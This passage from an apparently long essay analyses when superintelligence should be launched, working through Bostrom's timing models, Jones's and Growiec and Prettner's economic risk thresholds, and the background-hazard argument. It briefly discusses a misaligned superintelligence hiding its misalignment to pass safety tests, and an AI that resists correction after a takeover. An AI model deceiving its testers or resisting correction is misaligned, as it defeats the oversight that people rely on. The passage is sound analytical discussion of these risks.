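which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, *x* would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Even that is far above most of the estimates that alarm people.

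The same reasoning works for any death rates. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. Someone who faces a constant yearly death rate of *m* can expect to live 1/*m* years. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching then raises expected life, adjusted for quality, when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

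If life after launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent in the 1,400-year case and from 33 to 67 percent in the 60-year case. (Economists have built related models in which a planner trades economic growth against extinction.)

### How long to wait

Few people who want more caution want to wait forever, so Bostrom next asks when to launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. He assumes that research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. At 10 percent a year, a 50 percent risk would fall to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. The equivalent continuous rate, which makes the algebra easier, is *k* = −ln(1 − 0.10), or about 0.105.

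Suppose the risk has fallen to *P* and we consider postponing the launch by a moment. For each year of postponement, at the rates of that moment:

- people gain one year of ordinary life;
- the risk falls by *kP*, and since a successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years of life, that gains *kP*/*m*₁ years;
- a fraction *m*₀ of people die who would otherwise have had a 1 − *P* chance of living 1/*m*₁ years, which loses *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years.

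Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss:

1 + *kP*/*m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *P* gives the rule. Keep waiting while the risk is higher than

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*),

and launch once it has fallen to that level.

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and a 10 percent yearly cut in risk, the launch level is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes ln(0.5/0.186)/0.105 = 9.4 years to fall to that level. In his Appendix A, Bostrom uses calculus to find the launch date that maximizes expected life. His result is the same rule solved for time, and his table also gives 9.4 years for this case. If research makes no progress, *k* is zero and the rule reduces to 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀, or 97 percent, as in the simpler model.

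| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The waits calculated from the formula match those Bostrom prints, except for one. For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years, apparently copied from the entry beside it. The error doesn't affect his argument.

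If the risk starts at 50 percent, the longest of these waits occurs when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Very fast research soon makes the risk low enough to launch. If research is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk while people continue to die, so the best choice in the model is to launch at a risk that most people would find appalling.

In the 10 percent example, about a fifth of the people alive today die during the nine-year wait, and the launch then has a 19 percent chance of killing the rest. Someone alive today therefore has a 64 percent chance of reaching the long life. Their expected remaining life is about 910 years, compared with 700 if the launch happened immediately and 40 if it never happened.

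The example has a fifth of humanity dying in nine years, which is suspiciously high. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent would kill about 200 million of the world's eight billion people in the first year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent. The death rate among people now alive will eventually pass 2.5 percent as they grow old, but not for decades, so the assumption makes short waits look much deadlier than they are. The rule depends on the death rate at the time of the decision. At 1 percent a year, the launch level in the example drops from 19 percent to about 8 percent, and the wait grows from nine years to about seventeen.

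### Impatience, quality and caution

In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about what is far off, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year. An expected 40 years of life then counts as much as 18 undiscounted years, and an expected 1,400 counts as much as 33. The longer life is now worth less than twice the shorter one, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The discount rate also appears alongside *m*₀ and *k* in the denominator of the timing rule, which lowers the launch level and lengthens the wait.

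A better life after launch favors launching sooner, but only up to a point. With the same discount rate and a 10 percent yearly cut in risk, an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above 34 percent, however good the life that follows, because waiting improves the chance of reaching that life faster than death and impatience reduce its value. Discounting, which otherwise favors waiting, favors an earlier launch when the future is much better than the present, because an impatient person wants that future to start sooner.

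Most people also value the thousandth extra year of life less than the tenth. Bostrom points out that few of us would accept a coin toss between doubling our remaining life and dying immediately, even with an added $10,000. To represent this, he values *x* years of life in proportion to *x* raised to the power 0.74, an exponent typical of health economics. A life twice as long is then worth only 1.67 times as much, so anyone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss.

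For a starting risk of 50 percent and a 10 percent yearly cut, the three changes have these effects:

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years |
| With discounting, and life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years |
| With discounting, better life and risk aversion | 8.4 years |

None of them changes the wait greatly in this case, which is why Bostrom considers the pattern robust. They matter far more when research is slow. If research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, a starting risk of 50 percent calls for no wait in the basic model but a 29-year wait once he adds discounting.

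These averages hide differences in which launch date would be best for each person. The old and the sick may die before a safer launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose from an early one. Bostrom therefore expects that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch. He also considers the view that a full life lasts about seventy years and further years add little. That view would favor a later launch, because the old would gain little from a launch while the young would risk losing the years that most people get.

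He rejects it because extra years seem unattractive now mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could relieve. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's to prolong them. The argument from priority also assumes that the treatments would reach the poor. If rich countries got them first, the poor would face the same risk of extinction for a later benefit.

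### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The model so far assumes that AGI could be launched at any time and that safety improves steadily. But AGI has to exist before anyone can deploy it, and Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once it does, because researchers could then study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors and use it to help them. He assumes that the risk would fall at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on.

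Suppose AGI existed today and carried a 50 percent risk. By these assumptions the risk would be 35 percent after 0.3 years and 26 percent a year later. If progress then slowed to 5 percent a year, the best moment to launch would be at that point, 1.3 years after AGI appeared. (These calculations include the discounting, better life and risk aversion described above.)

Now suppose that AGI is five years away, and that safety research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until it arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause is again 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 20 percent. But if the decision-maker can bring AGI forward, the best plan in the model is to get it immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 26 percent. Everyone gets the benefits five years sooner, but the risk of extinction is six percentage points higher. Bostrom calls this approach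 "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should hurry towards AGI and then pause, because a month of safety work is most valuable just after AGI exists.

Bostrom's recommendation that the pause last about a year largely repeats his assumption that fast safety progress lasts about a year. Many entries in his table are exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes that progress slows down. Nobody has data on how safety research would go with a real AGI to study. The advice also requires a developer that can stop. Bostrom admits that the leading company is now only a few months ahead, so a developer could easily follow his advice to build AGI quickly and then be unable to follow his advice to pause.

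He then drops the assumption that anyone knows the risk. Suppose again that AGI exists today, and that the decision-maker considers seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent to be equally likely, with an average of 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. A pass lowers that average to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent.

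A decision-maker who responds to test results does better than one who fixes a launch date in advance. If later progress runs at 5 percent a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 percent to 21 percent. If it runs at 10 percent, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, at slightly higher risk. But the tests help only if dangerous systems fail them more often than safe ones. Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment, in which case the most dangerous system could pass every time.

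### What Bostrom does not recommend

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can just choose a launch date, and an attempt to impose a pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. One that covered only some countries or exempted the military could shift the work to less careful developers. Computing power could accumulate during a pause and make progress more abrupt afterward, or a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

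Bostrom's critics doubt that people will remember these cautions when they discuss the paper. Haggstrom calls the passage in which Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view a "deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as the mere result of a calculation. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis before the impersonal half. A reader in the online discussion predicted that people would repeat the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom answered that this was plausible, and that he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

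The complaint has some force, because in his conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. Someone who cares about future generations faces a different choice, since the patient in the story has no descendants whose existence depends on the operation.

### Whether the long lives would come

The models don't estimate how likely a successful launch is to bring lives of 1,400 years. Suppose the chance is only one in ten, and that people otherwise live as long as they would have without a launch. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, and launching is better than never launching up to a risk of 77 percent, so someone can strongly doubt the medicine and still favour a launch. The arithmetic is the same if one person in ten gets the treatment.

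That conclusion depends on counting distant years in full. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the same one-in-ten chance makes a launch worthwhile only if the risk is below about 7 percent, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate. If superintelligence also made everyone's life twice as good, whether or not people lived longer, the limit would rise to 54 percent. A reader who accepts ordinary discounting and doubts that ageing will be cured should therefore care less about the 1,400 years than about how much better life would become, and Bostrom's values for that improvement are assumptions.

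People may also be able to live long lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would change the answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. Several readers objected that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. He gives tables for a world in which mortality has already plummeted, but someone deciding today needs to know how likely that world is.

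Others asked why he ignored cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thought there was a decent chance that current preservation methods already work, but hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles are formidable. Longevity medicine had moved slowly, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he saw this as another reason to place any pause as late as possible. Bostrom concedes a good deal to the critics here, since governments could fund research on ageing without building AGI first.

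The model may also be wrong to treat failure as a quick death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than that of extinction, perhaps even 100 percent. But survival could be dreadful. One reader feared that those who controlled the systems would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as a 1,400-year life is good, launching would be better than never launching only if the risk of failure were no more than 49 percent, even without discounting.

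### People not yet born

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it kills the people alive at the time, and the absence of later generations is no further loss. A critic in the discussion thought most elected politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. In Bostrom's models, this would count as almost no loss unless the lack of children made life worse for those still alive.

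The same critic argued that, by this reasoning, every past generation should have staked humanity's survival on some faint hope of immortality. That overstates the problem, because the simplest model requires at least a one in 35 chance of success, and no alchemist could offer that. But if a medieval king had found an elixir with a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95 percent chance of killing them all, the calculation would have favoured using it, even though we would then almost certainly never have existed.

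Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He treats it as one voice in a "moral parliament", his image for dividing influence among several ethical theories when unsure which is right. He also thinks it describes actual politics better than the impersonal view does, because governments spend much more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave debts to future generations. The critic answered, rightly, that caring *less* about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. A government that steeply discounts future people's interests can still have a strong reason to avoid extinction.

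Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Another reader changed the Appendix A model by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example with a 50 percent starting risk and a 10 percent yearly cut, this extends the wait from nine years to almost twenty and reduces the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6. Near the best date, launching somewhat later harms the living only slightly and lowers the chance of extinction a lot. Anyone who gives future people even one seat in the parliament should therefore want a longer wait than the person-affecting models suggest. Bostrom acknowledges that his own earlier work shows that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

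### What else people want

A person-affecting view could still give weight to the future indirectly, because many people now alive want humanity to continue. Bostrom's calculation leaves out such wishes, since it counts only the length and quality of people's own lives. Critics in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentioned people who want happy lives for their children, do not want the world to end, or want to live in a world they understand.

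His answers vary in strength. He had already argued that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may accept haste for their parents' sake. On the wish to understand the world, he observed that most technology is already a black box to most people, and that AI could explain things better or even improve our minds. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in the analysis he had set aside. That is his weakest answer, because existing people have this wish, and a paper about what is good for them should not leave it to a study of future people.

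Haggstrom suspects that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would run for a thousand-year life, they would reject not only 95 percent but 20 and even 1. He cites no survey, and people can be confused about what is good for them. But overriding them on those grounds would be paternalism with an unusually high stake. (His separate complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent.)

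The surgery comparison is open to the same criticism, since a surgeon normally asks the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient who has the final say can still use an analysis of the risks, and that one can work out how a choice would affect various interests without deciding who should make it. He also expected processes that were neither ideal nor especially legitimate to settle the matter, so he saw the practical question as how people might nudge them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on the result.

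### Long lives for a few

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. One reader saw what this implies for a superintelligence that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent lives of 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than people can expect now. Under the simplest model, the launch is therefore an improvement, although almost everyone would call it mass murder.

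Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching AI raises life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that his later models include risk aversion and other considerations this one leaves out. He also saw two reasons to treat the lottery differently from launching AI. Deliberately killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the average outcome is the same. The lottery also produces extreme inequality because only a few people win, whereas with AI everyone would share the same outcome.

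The reader answered that the later models have the same structure at lower levels of risk. If launching is the better choice in a model despite a 20 percent chance that everyone dies, then killing a fifth of humanity for certain to give the others long lives should be equally good in terms of expected life. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should even prefer the certain killing, because the survivors can have children. So it is hard to condemn the killing and still accept the gamble, unless something other than its outcomes makes the gamble permissible.

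Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress might justify accepting the risk, but it suits a government that declines to ban AI better than it suits a company that launches a system it believes has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. His reply about inequality is stronger, since many people think it matters whether everyone faces the same fate. But it explains only why a shared gamble might be fairer than a lottery with a few winners, not why six more percentage points of extinction risk would be worth accepting to get the benefits five years sooner.

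## How much risk economic growth is worth

Bostrom measured the benefits of superintelligence mainly in extra years of life. The other great benefit people expect is wealth, and economists have studied how much danger it could justify. Their models use a *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who tries to maximize the population's total well-being. The planner must decide whether, or for how long, to use an AI that makes the economy grow several times faster but might kill everyone.

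How much risk economic growth is worth depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists call the benefit people get from consumption *utility*, and they assume that each extra dollar adds less of it than the last. Nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones remarks in a set of slides (Jones 2025), but people who already live well do want more years to enjoy it. As people get richer, they gain less from additional wealth and lose more by dying.

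The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how sharply the utility curve bends. If γ is 1, a case known as *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility can never exceed a fixed limit, however much consumption grows.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a simple model of this kind, which a journal published a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years. There is also a fixed yearly chance, δ, that everyone dies. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner should keep the AI running as long as

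δ × *v* < 10%,

because the left side is what another year of running it costs in expected loss of life, and the right side is what that year adds to consumption. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* starts at about 6.

If the yearly risk is 1 percent, it is worth continuing until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10. Under log utility, *v* rises so slowly that this takes 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much as at the start. The chance that everyone has died by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. If γ is 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, with an accumulated risk of 2 percent.

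If the yearly risk is 2 percent, δ × *v* is 12 percent on the first day, and the planner should never switch the AI on under any of these curves. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. Forecasters cannot tell the two apart, yet under log utility the planner should run the AI for forty years at the lower risk and not at all at the higher one.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, this person would want the AI to run for more than five years, accepting a total risk of about 10 percent, while the average American would not want it to run at all. The comparison assumes that growth reaches the poorer person at the same rate. Jones also wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk averse than other people.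 If so, a founder and a member of the public could agree on the probability of extinction and on how rich AI would make everyone, but still disagree about whether to build it.

### One gamble under two curves

A single gamble shows how much the curve matters. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone at once, and if it doesn't, everyone consumes ten times as much for the rest of their lives. Set today's consumption to 1 and the utility of death to zero. To match Jones's value of life, today's utility is then 6.

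- Under log utility, utility is 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption. Ten times today's consumption gives 8.3. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 8.3 = 6.6, which is more than 6, so the planner accepts it.
- With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*. Ten times today's consumption gives 6.9. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 6.9 = 5.5, so the planner refuses.

The two curves start at the same height and with the same slope, so people with different curves would agree about small pay rises and small dangers and disagree only about large gains. On the second curve, infinite wealth would give a utility of 7, so no gain in wealth could justify a risk above 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent.

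Jones's second model is stricter still, because people would get richer anyway. He assumes that the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, so the planner is buying earlier wealth, much of which would have come in time. The risk is now a single event at launch. Jones also tries an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, and cases in which AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. These are the highest risks the planner would accept:

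| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 2, replacing very fast growth with infinite wealth raises the limit on acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, but halving the death rate raises it by 24. Extra years of life aren't subject to the ceiling on the benefit from extra consumption. The planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year and people die at 1 percent a year, so the value of the future shrinks by 2 percent a year. Halving the death rate reduces that to 1.5 percent, which would justify a risk of roughly 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, even if nobody became richer.

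The effect of giving more weight to later generations depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI only brings wealth, a planner who discounts the future less will accept less risk, since there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting less makes the planner accept far more risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, reducing discounting to a very low level raises the limit from 30 percent to 91 percent. Jones explains this with a world in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, so a planner who adds up everyone's well-being without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

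That argument holds only if births continue at the same rate. If the world could hold only a fixed number of people, longer lives would leave room for fewer births, and the total would not rise. The planner would then have no reason to take the risk, although people already alive still might.

### Thresholds below one percent

Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrive at much lower limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They think it could bring explosive growth only if it also took over the important decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold back the economy. Their planner therefore chooses between 1.75 percent growth with people in charge and much faster growth under AI control.

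An AI that takes over can kill everyone in two ways. It may be misaligned from the start, or it may begin with good aims but resist correction when circumstances change. Let *p*₁ be the chance that such AI arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that it is misaligned, and *p*₄ the chance that an initially aligned AI cannot be corrected. The overall risk is

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

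If each of the four probabilities is one half, the result is 19 percent. The planner's limits apply to *p*₃ and *p*₄, the dangers that remain once AI has taken over, so those limits are not directly comparable to an overall estimate such as Hinton's.

In their main case, growth rises to 30 percent a year, the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year, and risk aversion is 1.5. The planner would then develop the AI only under these conditions:

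- If extinction would strike immediately, its probability must be below 0.28 percent. (In one passage the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent.)
- If extinction is certain but delayed, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If an uncorrectable AI would kill everyone after 50 years, the probability of that must be below 1.2 percent. This case also includes a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction.
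- If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never develop it.

The first three limits are equivalent. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up 0.28 percent of the value of a rich and lasting future, and everything after year 50 makes up 22 percent. A 1.2 percent chance of losing that 22 percent is also an expected loss of a little under 0.3 percent. The planner is willing to give up about 0.3 percent of the future's value for faster growth, whatever form the danger takes.

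"Never" is slightly too strong for the fourth case, because the planner would in principle accept a weak enough link between consumption and danger. That link would be too close to zero for the numerical method to detect. The case also assumes that the AI does nothing about the danger it creates. When Growiec and Prettner assume that the yearly risk levels off rather than rising forever, the planner accepts a long-run risk of just under 0.009 percent a year.

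The 0.28 percent limit is far below Jones's because of how Growiec and Prettner value a life. Growth of 30 percent rather than 10, and a risk aversion of 1.5 rather than 2, should make the limit higher than his 4.9 percent. But Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which being alive is worth no more than being dead, and their results imply that people start out at about 47,000 times that level. If subsistence costs a dollar a day, that means everyone already consumes about $17 million a year.

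People that rich have almost nothing to gain from growth. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption to them, compared with 6 in Jones's paper. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the limit rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. If we keep the dollar-a-day subsistence level but start people at $40,000 a year, the limit is about 6 percent. The 0.28 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out all but the safest AI. A planner with a limit of 6 percent would still reject most of the risks that prominent AI researchers describe, but one with a limit of 16 percent would accept some of them.

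### What it is worth paying to avoid the risk

A planner who would accept a gamble may still be willing to give up a lot of consumption to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much under log utility, which makes people less averse to the gamble. The planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk of extinction after 50 years. The share is 25 percent with 30 percent growth and 3 percent discounting. It is 87.5 percent for removing an immediate risk of 10 percent.

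Those shares would come out of an economy that is growing extremely fast. At 30 percent growth, people who gave up 87.5 percent of their consumption would be back at their original level in seven years. The payment also has to remove the risk completely, which no research programme is certain to do. Both 1 percent figures are also conditional on AI having already taken over. Growiec and Prettner associate this case with LeCun's low estimate, but their own illustration of his views puts the chance of a takeover at only one in 200, so his views would support a far smaller payment.

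Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a more modest answer using ordinary policy figures. American officials value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of national output a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

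In most of the cases that Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of output a year to reduce the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the whole world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but it would still have to grow several thousandfold to reach 1 percent of world output. The case for spending more is stronger than the case for any of the limits on tolerable risk, because people who disagree about whether to take the risk can still agree that it is worth reducing.

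### Why counting years gives a higher limit

Jones's 4.9 percent and the 97 percent in Bostrom's simplest model look like the products of different moral outlooks. Most of the gap comes from assumptions about death rates and discounting, as putting Bostrom's assumptions into Jones's model one at a time shows. Growth stays at 10 percent and γ at 2 throughout:

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
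|---|---|
| Jones's original case, with no gain in lifespan | 4.9% |
| After launch, people live 1,400 years on average | 50% |
| Without a launch, people live 40 more years, not 100 | 72% |
| No discounting of the future | 97% |

The acceptable level of risk therefore depends mostly on whether AI would defeat ageing. Someone who expects AI to make people richer but not longer-lived should accept at most a single-digit percentage risk, unless their utility curve is close to logarithmic. If they expect it to extend lives to 1,400 years, they can accept far more risk, even if further wealth means little to them.

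The remaining disagreement is about how good life could become. In some calculations, Bostrom assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. This is impossible on Jones's utility curve with γ at 2, since even infinite consumption would make a year only a sixth better than it is today. Under log utility, doubling the quality of life would take about 400 times today's consumption. Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, but much more mildly, and he applies it to years of good life instead of consumption.

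Estimates of risk aversion come from people choosing among the lives and incomes available now. We have no evidence about how people would value pleasures or abilities that don't exist yet, so the estimates may not apply to a future that has them. But the claim that superintelligence would make life many times better also rests on an uncertain assumption, which is that it would provide something money has never been able to buy.

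### Rivals, unequal gains and disasters short of extinction

These planners can always choose a world without the dangerous AI, but a company or country with a determined rival cannot. A single developer can therefore justify taking more risk than a planner could, but competition also makes developers hurry, which increases the risk. If all the developers could make a binding agreement, the planner's limit would still be the most risk they should accept together.

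The models also treat everyone as an average consumer. The limit should be higher if most of the new wealth went to the poor, and lower if most went to people who are already rich, because everybody would then face the danger for little gain in well-being. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they may understate the harm from misaligned AI if inequality matters in its own right.

Disasters short of extinction can strengthen or weaken the case for caution. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and including them would strengthen it. But a limit set for extinction risk is too strict for broader estimates such as Amodei's. With γ at 2, a collapse that permanently halved everyone's consumption would reduce utility from 6 to 5, a sixth of the loss from extinction, so the planner could accept about six times as much risk of such a collapse. If survivors faced lives worse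 than death, the limit would have to be lower than the one for extinction.

Jones notes two other omissions, and accounting for either would favour more caution. Like Bostrom's models, his treats the certain death of a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance of extinction as equally bad, but many people consider the second much worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. His limits apply only once the risk can fall no further, so a risk below the limit is not yet a reason to launch. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow a pause, and after correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found cases in which some pause was best.

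Finally, the calculations treat humanity's other dangers as fixed. A powerful AI might design vaccines and help prevent nuclear war, which would raise the acceptable risk, or it might make pathogens and escalation more likely, which would lower it. Growiec and Prettner think no one can tell in advance which effect would be larger, but they expect the danger from AI itself to be far greater than any other danger it could remove.

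## Whether faster development lowers the total risk

The planners in those models weigh the danger of AI against wealth and longer lives. Some advocates of speed claim that even people who care only about avoiding catastrophe should want superintelligence soon. Humanity is already in danger from nuclear weapons and from laboratories that can alter pathogens. If an aligned superintelligence could end those dangers, every year without it is another year in which one of them might destroy humanity.

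### Two kinds of risk

A *state risk* lasts as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition. An asteroid might hit an undefended planet in any year, and nuclear war is possible for as long as countries keep nuclear weapons. A *transition risk*, which some writers call a step risk, comes from a particular change, such as launching the first superintelligence, and ends once people have survived it. State risk accumulates over time, so a risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to almost 10 percent over a century. Waiting does not add to transition risk, and may reduce it if researchers use the time well.

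In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) roughly quantifies this trade-off. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes together pose a risk of about one in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay adds only 0.0001 percentage points of risk from them. Human-made dangers are much larger. A delay might also leave people to face other new technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology, without a superintelligence to help them.

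McAleese concludes that delaying AI reduces the total risk unless the other dangers exceed about 1 percent a year. On his own figures, the limit is nearer 2 percent at the start. This is because, if AI has a 50 percent chance of ending the world anyway, a war that ends it a year earlier takes away only a 50 percent chance of survival.

### Why safety outweighs speed on the impersonal view

The deaths of existing people during a delay matter greatly in Bostrom's 2026 models, but they count for little on the impersonal view because so many more people might live later. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins with an apparently overwhelming argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers powered by the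 stars could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The exact number of stars doesn't matter because it multiplies both losses.

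The conclusion depends on giving distant lives nearly full weight. Bostrom says it can still hold with some discounting, but a constant rate of 3 percent a year would reduce the ten million years to about four months. He also wrote in 2003 that someone who mainly counts existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since those people must be alive to benefit. His 2026 argument for an early launch follows that distinction.

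### When to launch in a dangerous world

Even someone who cares only about minimising existential risk has to decide how long to wait. Let *h* be the *background hazard*, here the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Let *P* be the risk of launching superintelligence now, and suppose that safety work cuts it at a rate *k*. Assume also that a successful launch ends all other existential dangers. If we start with a risk of *P*₀ and wait *t* years, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

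e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *P*₀e^(−*kt*)).

For each year of waiting, at the rates of that moment, safety work adds *kP* to the chance of a successful launch. Other dangers take away *h*(1 − *P*), because a catastrophe during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *kP* is greater than *h*(1 − *P*), so the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

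*h* / (*h* + *k*).

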